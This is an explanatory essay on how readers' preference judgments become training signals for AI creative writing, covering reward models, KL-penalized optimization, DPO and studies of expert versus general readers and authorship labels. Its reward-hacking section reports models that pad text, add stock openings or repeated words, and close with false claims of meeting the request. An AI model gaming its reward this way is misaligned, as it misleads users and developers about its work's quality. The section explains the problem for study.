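# Training signal for writing quality, creativity and aesthetic judgment

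## Turning readers' judgments into a training signal

A language model learns to write in two stages. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a sonnet or a shopping list, and it produces good and bad writing in roughly the same proportions as its training text. All later training is called post-training. Much of it depends on a training signal, meaning any information that marks some of the model's outputs as better than others. Image generators go through a similar second stage.

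For some tasks, a program can supply the training signal. It can compare the model's answer to a sum with the correct one, or run tests on software the model has written. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in its simplest form, with a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and −1 for anything else. The reference answer is a ground truth, which means its correctness doesn't depend on the opinions of the people judging it.

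A program can check that a short story about a lighthouse keeper runs to a thousand words and has a lighthouse in it, but no program can check whether the story is any good. A cleverer program would not fully solve the problem, because part of what people mean by "a better story" is that readers prefer it. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from mathematics and code, through questions with loosely structured answers, to creative writing at the far end.

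Developers collect readers' judgments and build a reward from them, commonly alongside rule-based checkers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes using such checkers for logic and code and a learned judge for tasks that no checker covers.

### Prompts, candidates and judgments

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied an early version of the method to fiction. GPT-2, a small model by present standards, continued fragments of books for 24 tokens, about a sentence. Hired labelers saw four continuations of each fragment and picked the most positive in tone in one version of the task and the most vividly descriptive in another. About 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model. After training on the descriptive task, its continuations beat those of the model without this training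 in 86% of comparisons.

Most later work follows the same steps. Developers gather prompts, the model writes several candidate texts for each, and judges choose the one they prefer. The judges may be professional writers, members of the public recruited online, or another language model. Each judgment yields a preference pair, which consists of two texts for the same prompt and a record of which one the judge preferred.

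The choice of candidates matters because, as Song (2026) points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, training can only act on sampled responses. For example, judges can't prefer a story in the second person if the model never drafts one.

Readers are asked to compare responses, rather than give marks out of ten or write model answers, because the alternatives are often harder to do well. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute scores in early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. This seems especially true of fiction, since many people who could not write a decent story can tell which of two they would rather keep reading.

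A second reader might still have chosen the other story. Researchers measure how far judges coincide as inter-rater agreement, often with a statistic called kappa, which takes out the agreement that guessing alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors read the same 100 pairs of story openings and pick the same winner in 70 of them. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

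Measured agreement is often around that level or lower. When Ziegler and colleagues did some of the four-way labeling themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. That is a kappa of about 0.47, among people who had designed the task together. They agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of the choices about tone, a kappa of about 0.17. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two large collections of judgments on general chatbot answers, using a variant of the statistic that counts near misses as partial agreement. For creative writing, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) lists low agreement and cost among the standing problems of human evaluation.

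A low kappa is hard to interpret on its own. It could come from careless judges, or from careful judges who like different things.

### From comparisons to a number

Training requires a reward for every text the model writes, and readers cannot judge millions of drafts. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how favorably readers would judge a text. They typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number.

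What connects that number to the readers' choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If text A has reward r(A) and text B has reward r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that a reader chooses A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The formula also gives the reward gap from readers' choices. If 75 of 100 readers choose A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If 90 choose A, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make readers' actual choices as probable as possible.

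Only the differences between rewards for stories written to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the reward of every story for a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without another reward to compare it with. For the same reason, no fixed reward value separates good stories from bad ones. If both candidates are dull, the reward model still learns which one readers found less dull.

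Some reward models are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before judging a response. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response is better. The developers convert this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate.

The reward gap also doesn't show how preferences are distributed among readers. In the earlier example, where 75 of 100 readers picked A, perhaps all 100 lean mildly towards A, and each would pick it three times out of four if asked repeatedly. Or 75 might always pick A and 25 always pick B. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half have no preference and choose at random because they have to give an answer, which gives A 50 votes plus 25. The reward gap is 1.10 in all three cases.

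In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices determine the average preference and nothing else about the disagreement, so collecting more of them will not help. They propose asking the same people twice. If all readers share a mild lean, a reader contradicts her own earlier choice 37.5% of the time, as often as two strangers disagree. If readers are split into two camps with fixed preferences, she never contradicts herself. The lasting split can therefore be measured by subtracting the rate at which readers contradict themselves from the rate at which different readers disagree. A "no preference" button identifies readers who would otherwise choose at random.

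The proof assumes that a reader's second answer is independent of her first, apart from her taste. This is optimistic for stories, because a reader may remember her first choice and repeat it, and a slight preference will then look like evidence of a distinct group of readers with firm tastes. But even a second answer that isn't fully independent adds information that the usual dataset lacks.

Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled choices settles their disagreements, even if the developers don't intend it to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the fitted reward ranks texts as a Borda count would, by their average chance of beating the alternatives. A story that sixty readers slightly prefer can therefore outrank one that the other forty love.

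### Optimizing against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers train the writing model to score well on it. They rarely let it chase the score freely. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over texts the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this distance.

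Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly because the reward model had learned from the starting model's texts, so its scores were less reliable on very different texts. The penalty also kept the continuations coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the original, since the labelers judged only style. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

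The objective has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write story A or story B, and the reward gap is the 1.10 from before. With β = 1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B, which happens to match the readers' split. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 9 to 1. With β = 0.1, it is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1, so the model almost never writes B, even though a quarter of the readers preferred it.

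So much of the effect on variety depends on a setting that readers did not choose. The formula also shows that the exact solution only reweights texts the starting model could already write. If a text has zero probability under the starting model, it still has zero probability after training, however high its reward.

Developers can't compute the solution directly, because the constant is a sum over every possible text, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. The model writes some stories, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. This cycle then repeats. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each update. A newer one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of stories for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

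Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The exact solution gives the best model's probabilities in terms of the rewards, so it can be rearranged to give the rewards in terms of the probabilities. The reward of a text then equals β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two texts for the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with an expression in the writing model's new and old probabilities, and fit the model directly to the recorded choices. Each update makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected one less so, with a stronger push where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run because the model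 does not have to write new drafts during training. But as Liu and colleagues stress, DPO still relies on the assumption that a single hidden score per text explains everyone's choices. Both methods are forms of preference optimization, which means training that makes preferred outputs more likely.

### Reward hacking

The reward is a prediction of readers' judgments, and training can raise it without improving the writing, which is called reward hacking. Suppose readers tend to choose the longer of two stories because longer stories are usually better developed. A reward model can detect length more easily than development, so the reward comes to track length and the writing model learns to pad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of the problem. Anything else that sways judges, such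 as a liking for familiar phrasing, can enter the reward in the same way.

Jia and colleagues describe models that end a piece of creative writing with a long explanation of how perfectly it meets the request, even when it does not. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) began opening its texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning..." because its reward model reliably gave them high scores.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked such a failure from start to finish. They trained a model to write short stories, using a Bradley–Terry reward model built from human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. The benchmark uses a language model as its judge, so the drop is only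 indirect evidence of what readers would think. The failure was also visible without a judge, because by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A program that checks sums leaves much less room for this, because making an answer longer doesn't correct a wrong total. Baldo and colleagues cite this as a reason developers can train much longer against checkable answers than against predicted preferences.

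Some of these habits are faults only when they recur across many answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to answers outside the nerdy personality. The company remarks that a single goblin could be harmless or even charming. A judge who compares two answers sees one goblin at most, so a preference pair cannot record that the same metaphor has appeared in thousands of other conversations.

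## What trained and general readers prefer in blind comparisons

Anyone collecting preference pairs for fiction has to choose which readers to ask, and studies that asked different readers have found opposite preferences. In 2024, Porter and Machery reported that general readers rated AI-generated poems more favorably than human ones, even those by canonical poets such as Shakespeare. The same year, a panel of writing professors, literary agents and trained authors compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-4 and two other models, and favored the AI story about 2% of the time.

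*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares several such datasets. Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, creative-writing students in 23%, and one group of critics in 13%. Preference for the AI text fell as readers' training increased, but the texts also differed between groups, so we can't tell from these percentages whether the readers or the texts made the difference. The business students read film synopses of about 80 words, half adapted from public film databases and half written by a small model trained for the purpose. The critics read 600-word synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4.

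### The same excerpts for both groups

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same texts to trained and general readers. They chose one passage by each of 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from American Master of Fine Arts programs (the usual graduate training for creative writers there), wrote new versions of these passages in the original author's voice. For each passage, the writers had a description of its content, a note on the author's style, twenty other excerpts and a limit of 450 words. They produced three versions per author and earned $75 for each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same prompt.

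For each of 30 living authors in the study, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete books minus the target passage. They then used each fine-tuned model to generate one excerpt.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. The researchers did not tell them which texts came from a model. To assess quality, judges saw a human version and an AI version and chose the better written one, with instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To assess fidelity, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to it in voice and style. Three writers and about twenty general readers answered each question for each pair, for a total of 10,920 judgments.

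### From odds ratios to win rates

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Each judgment enters the analysis twice, as one row for the AI text and one for the human text. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds for the human text are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

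odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The square root of the odds ratio gives the number of AI choices for every human choice. When experts judged the fidelity of fine-tuned text, the odds ratio was 8.16. Its square root is 2.86, which corresponds to an AI win rate of 74%. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an 8-fold preference, which a reader could easily take to mean eight AI choices for every human one, or a win rate of 89%.

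| AI text and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, fidelity | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The rows for prompted text average over three models, so the squaring rule holds only approximately there.

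With prompted models, experts preferred the human text on quality, while general readers leaned towards the AI text. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences on both questions, although their preference for the AI text on quality was modest (95% confidence interval 52% to 64%). General readers leaned further towards the AI text on quality after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models had some advantages. They were trained on an author's whole output, while the human writers worked from twenty excerpts. When a model's draft left out part of the required content, the researchers generated another. They also used GPT-4o to fix grammar, awkward phrasing and lapses of logic in the fine-tuned models' text, and the paper describes no such edit for the human writing. The human writers were mostly early in their careers and were imitating another author's style. The researchers did not compare the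 models' text with original writing by Ishiguro or Rooney, because readers could have recognized it or found it online.

Results also varied widely by author. Fine-tuned text won 93% of the quality judgments for Cheryl Strayed and 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro. Its share of the fidelity judgments ranged from 99% for Roxane Gay to 18% for Tony Tulathimutte, a novelist whose dense comic prose draws heavily on internet culture. Each of these figures rests on a single AI excerpt, so they may reflect an unusually good or bad draft as much as how hard an author is to imitate. The overall fine-tuned results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since their 4,320 judgments cover only 30 AI texts.

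A companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, gives more dramatic figures. There the experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs, where the table implies 73%. It is the same experiment with a different way of counting. The companion paper decides each pair by a majority vote of its three experts. If each expert independently picks the human text with probability 0.727, a majority does so with probability

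0.727³ + 3 × 0.727² × 0.273 ≈ 0.82

The two papers therefore don't confirm each other, and they differ on one conclusion. With 131 general readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but the later version of the main paper, with 516, found one.

Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 against 0.08 to 0.26. One general reader's choice on a particular pair therefore does not reliably predict another's. Still, general readers' overall preference for AI prose also appeared in a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Those readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI writing, so they knew that some of the passages were written by AI.

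These comparisons all used models from 2024 and passages no longer than about a page. Readers can judge voice and sentence-level skill from a 450-word excerpt, but not whether a plot holds together or the same phrase recurs in every chapter. The win rates for prompted text come from three older models, and a newer one could do better or worse with either group of readers.

### Who sits on the panel

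Suppose a developer pools the quality judgments on prompted text into one verdict. The odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, before rounding, imply AI win rates of 26.7% among experts and 57.4% among general readers. If experts supply a share e of the judgments, the pooled win rate is

57.4% − e × 30.7 percentage points

This falls to 50% when e is 7.4 / 30.7, or about 24%. For the same texts, AI wins 51% of the judgments if a panel of 100 includes 20 experts, but 48% if it includes 30. In the study, experts made up 3 of the 22 readers for each pair, so a researcher who ignored the distinction between experts and other readers would have reported a 53% win rate for AI.

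The tipping point differs from model to model:

| Prompted model | Expert win rate | General win rate | Share of experts at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 1% |

GPT-4o and Claude did almost equally well with general readers, but Claude did far better with experts. This ranking is rougher than the comparison with human writing because the models faced different human excerpts. For the fine-tuned models, any mix of general readers and experts gives a quality win rate between 58% and 70%, so the composition of the panel affects only the margin.

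The experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so a team that wants as many preference pairs as possible for its money will end up with few experts. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices will then mostly reflect what general readers like, and on these prompted texts it will reward the AI prose that experts rejected.

### Clichés and the AI detector

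The experts seem to have been put off partly by recognizable AI prose. Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to come from AI, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Under the statistical model, an excerpt in the prompted condition has a 69% chance of winning an expert's quality vote if its Pangram score is 0.1 and a 31% chance if the score is 0.9. For general readers, the chance rises from 44% to 56% over the same range.

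These figures add little to the finding that experts prefer human text, because Pangram gives most human excerpts a score of 0 and most prompted AI excerpts a score of 1. A preference for low scores is therefore nearly the same as a preference for human text, and it can't establish that experts reacted to whatever Pangram detects. The penalty for a high score disappears after fine-tuning, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%) scored high. The model's estimate for experts reading high-scoring fine-tuned text has an interval from 37% to 89%.

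Clichés are a more specific possible explanation for the link between Pangram score and experts' choices. The researchers had a Claude model list possible clichés in each excerpt, and two researchers separately removed false alarms. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to phrases both researchers kept. It correlates with the Pangram score at 0.60. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association passes through a third variable. For prompted text, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram score and experts' choices, and adding two more measured features brought the total to 25.4%. For fine-tuned text, cliché density accounted for only 1.3%.

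That leaves about three quarters of the link unexplained, and the experts' written reasons suggest part of the explanation. Of the three who read GPT-4o's prompted imitation of Tulathimutte, two objected to a simile about overcooked spaghetti, and two complained that the last line spells out what the paragraph has already made clear. A closing line can overexplain without using a cliché, so a count of clichés would miss this fault.

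The correlation between the experts' quality and fidelity choices also fell, from 0.64 on prompted text to 0.39 on fine-tuned text. For general readers it changed little, from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that telltale signs of AI in the prompted text had lowered the experts' judgments on both questions.

### Do experts see more, or like different things?

Experts may notice things in a text that general readers miss, or both groups may notice much the same things and value them differently. The win rates can help us roughly distinguish these explanations. If general readers shared the experts' taste but noticed less, their choices would be a noisier version of the experts', and their win rates would fall on the same side of 50% but closer to it.

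If general readers were only worse than experts at noticing differences, their results would be pulled toward 50%. Only the result for the fidelity of prompted text could fit that explanation, with experts at 29% and general readers at 51%. On the quality of prompted text, the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. On fine-tuned text, general readers are further from 50% than experts on both fidelity and quality. Something in the AI text therefore attracts general readers, and either it attracts experts less or something else outweighs it for them.

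A better version of the perception account passes this test. Perhaps all readers like smooth, clear prose and can see that the AI text has it, but only experts also notice the clichés and overexplaining. General readers would then give the AI text credit for its smoothness and clarity without marking it down for the clichés, which they would dislike if they noticed them. If so, the gap should shrink when fine-tuning removes the clichés, and the gap in quality win rates does shrink, from 30 percentage points to 12.

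The fidelity question gives the perception account some further support, because taste should matter less in judging resemblance. Even with the original passage in front of them, general readers agreed with the experts on prompted text no more often than chance, while the experts agreed with one another fairly well.

The readers' written reasons are harder to interpret. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised text that flows well or is easy to follow. Experts wrote more, an average of 126 words to 79, and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's perspective or how an image works. This looks like sharper perception, but the experts were also paid more and had years of practice in this kind of commentary.

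In several examples, the general reader noticed the same feature as the expert but disliked it. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were so unbearably long. On the fine-tuned imitation of Tulathimutte, an expert admired the slangy voice, while a general reader found the conversational style hard to follow and wanted something plainer. These disagreements reflect a difference in taste, or in how much work a reader is willing to do.

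The distinction between expert and general readers is also less firm than it sounds. After learning which texts were AI-generated, one of the expert writers admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something more unusual. People who have just had unwelcome news about their judgment may be too critical of it, but it is plausible that an expert working through a batch of ten pairs sometimes reads the way a general reader does.

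The experts' high agreement may reflect their similar schooling. Writing programs have taught slogans such as "show, don't tell" for decades, and one expert preferred a human imitation of Junot Díaz because it shows while the AI version tells. The human writers had learned the same rule, since the same 28 people served as both writers and judges in this study. A kappa of 0.6 means that these readers share a standard, but another literary culture might have taught a different one.

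Marco and colleagues favor taste as the explanation. Their data covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, using 17 measurable features, and recorded how heavily the prediction relied on each feature. They then grouped the readers by these weights, without using information about their backgrounds. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics into the other, while writing students were spread across both.

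Sentence length, nested clauses and readability mattered most for the general readers' group, who tended to favor synopses that combined long, layered sentences with easy words. For the critics' group, the important features included the spread of topics, variation in sentence length, the range of rhetorical devices and changes in mood. Critics favored less uniformly cheerful texts. On a scale where 0 is neutral, Pron's synopses averaged 0.05 for positive sentiment and GPT-4's averaged 0.78. Neighboring sentences were also less similar in the critics' favorites, which may mean critics enjoyed being surprised.

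The groups read different texts, which weakens this as evidence that their tastes differ. Of the 101 readers, 68 were the business students, who read 80-word synopses containing about one kind of rhetorical device each. The texts the critics read contained roughly eight to eleven. The students therefore had little opportunity to reward rhetorical range. One of the reported differences also looks like a measurement error. Marco and colleagues list varied vocabulary among the things general readers reward, but the average scores they report for it on these synopses are negative. Their formula divides one count by another, so it can't produce a negative number.

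For *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave a hundred German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote stories on the same topics. General readers, 380 in all, then read and rated one story each, with no mention of AI until the end. They found the human stories slightly more absorbing, at 4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings for enjoyment, appreciation and novelty did not differ significantly.

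The absorption result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.042 is the only one of four main comparisons below the usual 0.05 threshold, and a standard correction for four tests would lower that threshold to 0.0125. The null result for enjoyment may not generalize, since Raffloer and Green (2025) found that readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

Pronouns may explain much of the gap in absorption between the students' stories and ChatGPT's. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories and 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and personal pronouns of all kinds accounted statistically for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap. Appel and colleagues did not vary the pronouns experimentally, so the actual cause may be first-person narration or direct speech. But if pronouns did have an effect, they influenced readers who, on average, could not reliably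 tell the AI stories from the human ones and probably never thought about pronouns. Readers can respond to a feature they couldn't name, so the thin reasons general readers give don't prove that they perceive little.

None of these studies ran the experiment that would best show whether general readers miss the flaws experts see or notice them and don't mind. Researchers could show general readers the prompted pairs again with the clichés and overexplained lines underlined, then test the same readers on new, unmarked pairs. If their choices moved towards the experts' and stayed there, they had been missing something they care about, and developers could get expert-like judgments from ordinary readers after a short lesson. If they still chose the AI version with its clichés underlined, a lesson would not help, and the developer would still have to decide whose taste to train on.

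## How authorship labels and question format change readers' ratings

Ratings depend on how a story is presented as well as on who reads it. The same people will score a story differently if they believe something different about its author, or if they read it beside another story instead of alone. Two teams could collect judgments of identical texts from similar readers and still train their models toward opposite preferences.

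*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, separated the effect of a story's text from the effect of its authorship label. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The label named either a human or an AI as the author, and some labels were false. According to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and ratings rose by about a further 3% when readers believed a person had written the story.

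The label result is more reliable than the comparison between AI and human writing, because the same stories appeared under both labels. The comparison used only three stories of each kind, and three different ones might have reversed the result.

In two further experiments, 905 adults read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other; guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the two groups were about equal in size, 39% is more than four standard errors below chance, too far to be bad luck. Those readers were responding to a real difference between the stories but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps they assumed a person had written the story they liked better. People who reported more expertise with AI did better, while expertise in fiction did not help.

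### The penalty for an AI label

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment kept the texts the same and varied what readers believed about the author. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, puts the average penalty for disclosing AI at 6.2%.

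*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the team's many attempts to reduce the penalty readers give writing labeled as AI-generated, none of which reliably worked. The team tried first and third person, poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and characters who were animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence. They also had people read about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, gave the AI a name and a gender, and described it as a tool used by a person.

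A few of the changes had apparent effects that failed to replicate. Alien characters reduced the penalty in creativity and enjoyment ratings in one experiment but not in the next. Humanizing the AI increased the penalty in one experiment and had no detectable effect in two repeats. Across 16 experiments, most with several measures, a few such results will turn up by chance.

The final experiment used prize-winning stories by human writers. Calling them AI-generated lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting them to a person working with AI lowered it by 0.390. Disclosing some help from a model may therefore lose a writer as much goodwill as disclosing that a model wrote the whole story.

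*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label among 254 readers of 200-word stories by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, a drop of 4%. The study was too small to detect a difference of that size, so its results don't contradict the larger project. Stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37, though this difference could also be chance.

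The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes under the human label and 6 minutes under the AI label. Readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.29. This could mean that apparent effort makes a story more enjoyable, or that people who enjoy a story assume someone worked hard on it. The same doubt applies to the explanation Raj and colleagues favor, that AI writing seems inauthentic, because someone who already dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason.

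### Ratings against money and time

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story low, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether they would also give up less money or time for a story they knew AI had written. They had GPT-4 write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half of the 654 readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

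The researchers stopped the story midway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. A randomly drawn price then decided whether each reader got the ending, so it was in readers' interest to answer honestly.

The AI label lowered an index of quality ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and their reading times by about 2%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

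The experiment was too small to detect the drop in offers that the lower ratings would predict, so it doesn't show that readers' spending contradicts their ratings. Across readers, one standard deviation on the quality index went with an extra 4.8 cents, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by about 0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents. The observed difference of 0.2 cents had a p-value of 0.86, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.1 cents and a margin of about two cents either way. A real drop of 1.3 cents fits within that margin. The study does rule out a large effect on spending, at least among people who have already read half the story, though someone who dislikes AI writing might never have started it.

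### Scoring one text, choosing between two, ranking several

Labels can have a different effect when readers compare texts directly. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them. The study asked 556 readers whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched each style they were given. The passages had no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The last column shows the readers' choices as reward gaps, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

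| Labels | Readers choosing the AI text | Reward gap, AI minus human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | +0.21 |
| Correct | 47.8% | −0.09 |
| Swapped | 61.5% | +0.47 |

A reward model trained on the unlabeled choices would favor GPT-4's passages. One trained on the correctly labeled choices would slightly disfavor them, although 47.8% is not clearly different from an even split.

The three rows nearly fit a simple sum in which the AI text adds 0.19 and a human label adds 0.28. The label therefore mattered more than the text, whereas in *Bot or not* it mattered less. One reason may be that readers who see two labels side by side can't overlook the contrast. When Todasco and Cesare showed one story at a time, 14% of readers could not correctly recall the authorship information afterwards. The human label also included Queneau's name, so some of the 0.28 may reflect respect for a famous author.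 Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only with language models as judges.

Most preference pairs used in training contain two drafts from the same model. If knowing that a model wrote them lowers a judge's opinion of both drafts equally, the penalty cancels out, because only the difference between rewards counts. It doesn't cancel out if the label lowers opinions of some genres more than others. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made contemporary fiction less absorbing but had no such effect on science fiction. Judges who know they are reading AI drafts might therefore favor science fiction slightly more often. The inconsistent results with alien characters suggest that any such bias is small.

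The question format can also reverse a preference when there are no labels. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact copy or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact copy and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number to compare it with, but anyone can recognize a torn cover. Fiction may work similarly. A reader can spot a clumsy sentence in a story read alone, but might notice that the story's imagery is stale only after reading a fresher version.

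A reader who ranks four stories supplies six pairwise comparisons, while one who only picks the best supplies three from the same reading. But ranking also forces readers to be consistent. Someone who puts A above B and B above C cannot choose C over A, as she might if she judged each pair separately. Rankings therefore hide some of the inconsistency that would help researchers distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

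### Independent scoring by experts

Creativity researchers often use a more elaborate method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). Judges who know the field independently score every piece, with each judge seeing the pieces in a different random order. They rate the pieces against one another rather than against an absolute standard, and receive no definition of creativity. A piece counts as creative to the extent that the judges agree it is.

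Panels typically report reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. These look much better than the kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 among the expert writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but they measure something else. They usually describe the reliability of the panel's average score, which rises as judges join. If a panel of k judges has reliability R, the reliability of one judge is

R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

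For ten judges and a panel reliability of 0.8, this gives a single-judge reliability of 0.8 / (10 − 7.2), or about 0.29. A panel's average can therefore be stable even though its members often disagree, and a developer who replaces the ten experts with one will lose most of that stability.

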